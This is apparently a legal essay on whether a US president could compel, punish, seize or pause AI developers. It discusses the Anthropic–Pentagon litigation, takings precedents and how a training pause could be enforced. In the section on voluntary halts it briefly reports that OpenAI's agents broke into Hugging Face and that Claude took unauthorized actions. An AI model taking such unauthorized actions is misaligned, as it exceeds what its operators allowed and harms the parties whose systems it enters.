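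Özden's account, in which Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution, fits a demand for retraining better than it fits the events of February 2026. The evidence in Lin's court indicated that the limits on military use were contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing and no way to check, and that the Pentagon was demanding that the company drop them. A court would see much less expression in a contract term than in a set of values. Refusals that come from training are an obstacle in other settings, though. Lin recounts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had prompts refused in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model.

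If officials demanded retraining, the government's most useful precedent would be *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had threatened to cut universities' federal funding if their law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools said this forced them to endorse the military's policy against gay soldiers, which they opposed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because hosting recruiters is conduct rather than speech, and students would not assume the school shared the recruiters' views. The president's lawyers would similarly argue that nobody would mistake a military model's answers for Anthropic's opinions.

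Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), which held that Congress could require law schools to give military recruiters equal access, is a limited precedent for compelling Anthropic's researchers to work. The law schools only had to host recruiters, whereas the researchers would have to build something they objected to. The Court also relied on Congress's power to raise armies, which a president acting alone does not have. In its 2016 dispute with the FBI, Apple argued that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the iPhone another way before a judge ruled on that argument.

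A court that accepted Özden's argument would probably apply strict scrutiny or forbid the order outright. The company's weak point is that judges might see retraining as engineering. If the Pentagon asked for a model that could plan a drone strike, the request would sound more like a product specification than a statement of belief, and Anthropic would have to show that the change altered the values it had written down. Officials could strengthen their case by specifying a result and letting the company choose the method. Özden accepts that a law against robots killing people would face a less strict test than a law against training them to kill, because a company could comply with the first by adding a hardware lock or a filter.

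Özden also acknowledges that if training a model's values is protected expression, a democratic legislature would find it hard to ban dangerous values. In Özden's example, a company sells robot bodyguards that kill too readily, and a law against training them that way would have to survive strict scrutiny. But without First Amendment protection, a law could require every model to praise the current president, and developers could not object on free speech grounds. Özden prefers the first risk. Anthropic, which supports AI regulation, might have had reasons not to press the First Amendment argument.

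### Punishing a company for its stated policy

Anthropic's lawsuits concern the fifth way of controlling a developer, punishing it for what it says. The company does not have to show that code or weights are speech, so it avoids most of the uncertainty above. It must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. In Lin's court, the government can then defeat the claim only by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

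Lin ruled on Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The government argued that a contract dispute involves no speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had publicly explained its limits on weapons and surveillance, and that how the military should use powerful AI is a matter of public concern.

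Lin relied on the government's own words to determine its motive. A four-page memorandum justifying the designation said that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". A day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company. In March, when she first blocked the measures, she had called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

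She also refused to apply the more lenient rule that courts use when the government disciplines its own employees or contractors, which weighs their speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. Officials had gone far beyond ending a contract by trying to cut the company off from private firms too. Under that reasoning, a president who seized a developer could not rely on the lenient rule either.

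The federal appeals court in Washington saw the same events differently when, on 25 September, it upheld a second designation made under another statute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the First Amendment part of Judge Katsas's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that excluding Claude had harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still signed a contract with it in 2025. Officials acted only after it refused a contract term they considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not address the First Amendment claim.

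The two courts drew opposite conclusions from very similar histories. Katsas reasoned that the company's speech had not changed, so its refusal must have caused the exclusion. Lin reasoned that the company's limits on military use had not changed either. The Pentagon had praised Claude and given Anthropic a top-secret clearance during the two years those limits were in place, so she thought the public quarrel had caused the punishment. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because on 26 February Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand and criticised it in the same public statement. Lin's evidence of motive is stronger for the orders she reviewed, since Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings had no obvious connection to the safety of Pentagon systems. Katsas's argument is stronger for a simple decision not to buy from a company that will not accept the terms.

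Neither court decided whether Claude or its weights are speech. Lin expressly left open Anthropic's claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides agreed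 to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

A president who seized Anthropic after a public quarrel would face the same dispute about motive, with far more at stake than lost contracts. His lawyers would say he acted because the company had refused to supply something the country needed, and Katsas's opinion would support that argument. To rebut it, the company would need evidence like the memorandum and social media posts that persuaded Lin. The company would have a harder time winning on this ground if the president kept his reasons private, though he would still need legal authority to seize it.

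## Whether an order to pause training is a seizure

A president who only wanted to stop companies from building a dangerous model might leave their offices, files and staff alone. Suppose he signs an executive order, citing no statute, that bars every company in the United States for 90 days from doing training runs above a stated size. The government takes possession of nothing, appoints no manager and copies no files. Companies can still sell access to their existing models and train smaller ones.

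An order to pause training would need a way to measure the size of a training run. President Biden's 2023 reporting order set its threshold at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations in a run. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40 per cent of that, 100,000 chips would cross the threshold in about 29 days.

Whether an order to pause training is a seizure depends on which part of the Constitution the company invokes. If the company argues that the order violates the separation of powers, a court would decide whether the president may give it. Under the Takings Clause, the court would decide whether the government must compensate the company, and under the Fourth Amendment, whether officials have interfered with the company's possession of its property.

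### Making law without taking property

Black's main objection in 1952 was that Truman had made law, and a president who ordered a pause would be making law more plainly. Truman's order concerned one wage dispute and applied to companies named in an attached list. A pause order would set a general rule of conduct, binding even companies that did not yet exist, and the Commerce Department would probably have to write regulations defining a training run and granting exemptions. Black wrote that the Constitution limits a president's part in lawmaking to recommending laws he thinks wise and vetoing those he thinks bad. On that reasoning, the pause could fail under *Youngstown* even though the government had seized nothing.

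Government lawyers would argue, as they might about copied weights, that the case was only about possession. Black did conclude in the Court's opinion that "this seizure order cannot stand". They could add that many executive orders give reasons, set rules and tell officials to write more, so Black cannot have meant that every order of that form is void. But most of those orders carry out a statute or manage the government's own staff and contracts, and the pause would do neither.

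The narrow reading leaves out Black's reasoning and fits badly with what courts have done. Judge Pine barred Sawyer both from keeping the mills and from acting under the order's "purported authority". In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court applied Jackson's three categories to a president who had not seized any property. When Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* claim in 2026, she did not rely on the simplest answer, that nobody had seized the company.

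Not taking possession could still help the president, because the statutes that hurt Truman dealt with seizure and Congress has not regulated domestic model training. A pause would therefore fit Jackson's middle category better than a takeover would. Its 90-day limit would also make it resemble the short, automatically ending measure on which Frankfurter declined to comment, especially if the order asked Congress to decide before the pause expired.

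Mark and Scher argue that the major questions doctrine would require new legislation before agencies could restrict the release of AI models. The doctrine concerns how to read a statute, so it does not strictly apply to a president who cites none. But it would be odd if an agency with a vague statute had less power to halt an industry than a president with no statute. They also mention, without elaborating, that emergency-powers legislation might allow restrictions in a true emergency.

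A president who ordered a training pause on the general ground that AI might become dangerous would probably lose in court. He would have a real chance of winning if he could show that a particular kind of training run had already produced systems their developers could not control, and that Congress needed a few weeks to act. A short halt on those facts would be easier to defend than any other use of inherent power against AI developers.

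### Two coal and gold mine cases

In two wartime mining cases, the Supreme Court made compensation under the Fifth Amendment depend on whether the government had taken possession.

In May 1943 President Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take over coal mines to avert a national strike. The Pewee Coal Company's managers kept running its mine, but the government made mine officials agree to act as its agents, fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!". The government held the mine until 12 October. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co* (1951), Justice Black, writing for himself and three other Supreme Court justices, concluded that the seizure was real. He reasoned that the government had proclaimed it was taking possession, so it was in the mining business and had to bear the losses its operation caused. Justice Stanley Reed agreed with the result,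 which gave it a majority.

Pewee lost $36,128.96 while the government held the mine, but the trial court attributed only $2,241.26 of that to the government, mainly because of a wage increase. Black thought it did not matter whether Pewee would have lost more without the takeover.

The gold mine owners lost far more and received nothing. In 1942 the country was short of copper and other metals, and of skilled miners to dig them. On 8 October the War Production Board issued Order L-208, which required gold mines to stop new development within seven days and nearly all operations within 60. It exempted small mines, much as the pause would exempt small training runs. Officials hoped the miners would move to copper, but few did. The board revoked the order on 30 June 1945, nearly 33 months later.

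The mine owners sued, and the government estimated its possible liability at $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958, text on FindLaw), Justice Burton held for the Court that there had been no taking. The government had never occupied or used the mines or made the owners sell their equipment, and it had left the miners free to go where they liked. The Court reasoned that wartime shortages justified the restriction and that the owners' losses were incidental to it.

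Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought the order had the same practical consequences as taking temporary possession of the mines. The comparison with Pewee strengthens his point, since a company whose managers kept working under a government flag recovered money, while companies that had to shut down did not. Still, the distinction between taking possession and ordering a shutdown is easy to apply, and it favours the president, because the hypothetical order leaves every developer in possession of its property. That order would also disrupt a developer less than L-208 disrupted the gold mines, since the developer could keep selling its existing models.

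But Burton was describing the damage from "lawful regulation". L-208 cited acts of Congress, and the pause would cite none. Burton added in a footnote, citing *Youngstown*, that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction rather than compensation. A developer that thought the pause unlawful would therefore do better to ask a judge to stop it than to wait and claim payment. It would have to sue quickly, because the Supreme Court ruled on the steel seizure 55 days after Truman's order, and a ruling that fast would leave only 35 days of the pause.

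### A temporary ban at Lake Tahoe

The Court returned to temporary restrictions in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Building around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, was washing nutrients into the lake and feeding algae that clouded the water. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* recounts that Congress approved an agreement between the two states requiring a regional agency to write a new plan. While working on the plan, the agency stopped most building on the most sensitive land from August 1981 to April 1984.

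An earlier ruling had held that a permanent ban on all economic use of land is normally a taking, and the landowners argued that a temporary ban must also be one for as long as it lasts. The Court rejected that argument, as the Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) reported the next day. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, kept the rule from *Pewee Coal* that the government has a "categorical duty" to pay when it physically takes possession of property (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). He preferred to judge restrictions on use case by case.

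Judges do that weighing under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the owner has lost, how far the restriction upsets the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action the government has taken. The trial judge in the Tahoe case found no taking under that test, partly because people there usually held land for years before building. The landowners dropped that argument on appeal, so the Supreme Court did not rule on it.

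A developer could not show that a 90-day pause was automatically a taking, because the Supreme Court held that the Tahoe building ban, which lasted almost eleven times as long, was not. It could still argue that delay does more harm in AI. A building plot was still there when the Tahoe ban ended in 1984, and was perhaps worth more, whereas a developer that cannot train for three months may find that its best model is out of date. Under the *Penn Central* test, the developer could argue that it invested in chips expecting to use them while they were new.

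The government's best answer comes from its own Tahoe brief, where it stressed that the ban spread its burdens and benefits across a broad group of landowners. Similarly, if the pause stopped every large American developer at once, none of them would lose ground to another. An order that named only Anthropic could not be defended this way and would look much more like a penalty. Even a general order would leave foreign developers free to continue.

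Renewal is another weak point. According to a case comment on The Volokh Conspiracy, Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that officials can extend a temporary ban and repeal a permanent one. He would have counted the Tahoe ban as lasting six years, because he blamed the agency for a court injunction that blocked its later plan. If a president renewed a 90-day pause twice, a court would have good reason to judge the pause by its actual length.

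### The cost of 90 idle days

An illustration gives a sense of the money involved. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and leaves them idle for the whole pause:

100,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days = $432 million

That is about 4 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

The figure could be too high, because the developer could use the chips to answer customers' requests or run smaller experiments instead. A company short of compute would do so at once. The developer's loss would then be the difference in value between the forbidden run and the next-best work.

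The figure could also be much too low. It leaves out the salaries of the idle training team, the expense of restarting an interrupted run, and the revenue lost by releasing a model three months late. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value while they sit idle. If 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each and last five years, they lose about $148 million in value over 90 days under straight-line depreciation, and probably more in practice, since chips are worth most when they are new. That loss is not additional to the rent, because rent already covers the owner's depreciation.

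The largest omission is the developer's lead. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months apart from one another. If Chinese developers kept their pace and American ones made no progress, a 90-day pause would use up a quarter to half of a six-to-12-month lead. Such leads are not sold, so a court would have no market price for the loss.

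Even if the pause were a taking, a judge might not compensate the developer for its lost lead. Black wrote in *Pewee Coal* that fair compensation for temporarily possessing a business is ordinarily the reasonable value of using the property, which here comes close to the rent on the chips. The developer would cite *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had taken over an Omaha laundry during the war, and the Supreme Court let the owner claim for damage to its customer routes as well as for the use of its plant. A developer's lead resembles those routes because it is part of what makes the business worth more than its machines.

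All this matters much more to what the government might owe than to whether the president may act. The steel companies won because the president lacked authority to seize their mills, whatever the mills were worth, and a pause that cost a developer one dollar would still need a source of authority. Cost does bear on the president's power under Justice Douglas's argument that only Congress can authorize a taking, because only Congress can pay for it. If a court held that the pause took property from several developers, the government would owe perhaps billions of dollars that Congress had not approved. The president therefore has a strong interest in keeping the order similar to the one in *Central Eureka*, which the Court held was not a taking. A large loss that money could not easily repair would also help a developer get an injunction.

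### Interference with possession

A developer's argument would be weakest under the Fourth Amendment, where a seizure of property requires meaningful interference with possession. During the pause, the developer would keep its chips, data and half-trained weights, and could move them, sell them or use them for other work. A ban on one use of a computer is similar to a speed limit, which restricts how a driver uses a car without taking possession of it.

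But officials can interfere with possession without carrying anything away. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), police who suspected that a man had hidden marijuana in his home kept him from going in alone for about two hours while they got a warrant. The Supreme Court treated this as a temporary seizure, but a reasonable one, because the police had good grounds and acted quickly. If officials locked a data centre or stopped engineers from logging in, a court could find a seizure on the same reasoning, and a seizure lasting ninety days would be far harder to defend than one lasting two hours.

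Under the Fourth Amendment, how officials enforce the pause would matter more than how the order is worded. A judge could uphold the order under the amendment and still find that padlocking the developer's doors violated it.

### Halts that companies choose and halts that Congress authorises

AI developers have already paused training without an order. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. Anthropic later paused some of its own training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning.

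Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would grow longer if progress on safety did not satisfy the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, which suggests that investors could accept the delay, though not necessarily that they liked it.

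A voluntary delay raises no constitutional problem because the company can end it whenever it likes, but that is also its weakness as a safety measure. Anthropic's delay also does not bind its rivals, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. A president could quote their letter as evidence that the industry wanted government action, though asking for help to build a mechanism is not consent to an order.

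These pauses also make urgency harder to claim, because a court may doubt that the president had to order developers to stop if they will do so when asked. But asking does not always work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official's account that the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause a release before turning to export controls in June.

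Congress could authorise a compulsory halt. The SAFE AI bill would do this by letting the government limit the growth of capabilities. Amodei's essay proposes a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Mark and Scher compare such approval systems with existing ones such as nuclear licensing, in which a power company needs permission to build a reactor and again to operate it. An AI developer might likewise need one approval to train a model and another to release it.

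A statute would put the president in Jackson's strongest category and weaken claims for compensation. The Justice Department's Tahoe brief quotes a 1985 ruling that a permit requirement does not by itself take property, since the government may grant the permit. Congress could also provide inspectors, deadlines and penalties. A statute would still leave some grounds for a lawsuit. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department used its statutory powers to order a six-month halt to drilling at 33 deepwater wells, but a federal judge blocked the order because officials had not justified so broad a ban. Mark and Scher also warn that agencies' normal procedures may be too slow for AI.

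| Halt | Who decides | Legal basis | Length | Penalty for carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | The company | None needed | At least six weeks | None from the government |
| Gold mine order, 1942 | War Production Board | Acts of Congress | Nearly 33 months | Fine or prison |
| Hypothetical pause | The president | Inherent power | 90 days | None that the president can create alone |

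### Checking a company that says it has complied

The last entry in the table would be a serious practical problem because only Congress can create a federal crime, so the president could not send anyone to prison for ignoring the pause. He could ask a judge to order a defiant company to obey. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike without relying on a statute, because the strike was blocking the mail and trade between states. A training run blocks neither. The judge would also have to decide whether the pause was lawful before enforcing it, so the president would be defending the order in court when he needed people to obey it.

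A company that claimed to have obeyed would be harder to deal with. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a coordinated pause would hold only if the leading developers could credibly show that they had slowed. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that monitoring alone is enough. He points out that banking regulators have an effect because serious government penalties back them.

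Some signs of a large training run are hard to hide. Tens of thousands of chips working on one model use a great deal of power and constantly exchange data, and the cloud provider that owns them knows which customer reserved them and for how long. But the provider usually cannot see what the chips are computing, and officials could not tell from power use alone whether a cluster was training a model or answering customers' requests, which the order allows.

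The developer could also keep training while staying within the wording of the order. It might divide one long run into several shorter ones, each starting from the weights saved by the last, and claim that each was below the threshold. It could improve an existing model by having it produce answers and rewarding the good ones, and argue that producing the answers was not training. Or it could move the run to a data centre abroad. A carefully written order would apply the threshold to all the operations that contributed to a model, including those in earlier stages, but officials would then need the company's internal records to count them.

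In 1942 the War Production Board could demand those records. Its Order L-208 required mine owners to keep accounts of their equipment and output for at least two years, file reports and open their books to inspectors. Anyone who concealed a material fact faced a fine or prison. The president could use the DPA's information power in the same way while the act remains in force, but he would then be relying on a statute for the records and inspections needed to enforce the order.

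Even without the DPA, the president could rely on the criminal law against lying to federal officials about a matter within their jurisdiction. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a union officer's conviction for a false statement without deciding whether the government had been entitled to require the statement. A developer that secretly kept training and told the Commerce Department that it had stopped could therefore face prosecution even if the pause order was unlawful. A developer that openly refused to stop, or declined to answer, would have committed no crime under the order.

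Inspections would give better evidence. In 2026 METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders with enough access can evidently measure the pace of development, but Anthropic had invited METR. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even Congress could not authorise safety inspectors to enter a workplace without a warrant if the owner objected. Before issuing a warrant to enforce the pause, a judge would want to know what law the company had broken.

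If officials could neither verify the pause nor punish a breach, they would be tempted to control the machines directly. They might station engineers in the data centre with authority to stop any job, or require the company's managers to take instructions from the Commerce Department. Either step would make the pause easier to enforce, but would also bring it closer to what the government did at Pewee's mine. The company could then demand payment for a taking, and the president could no longer argue that *Youngstown* was irrelevant because the government had not taken possession.
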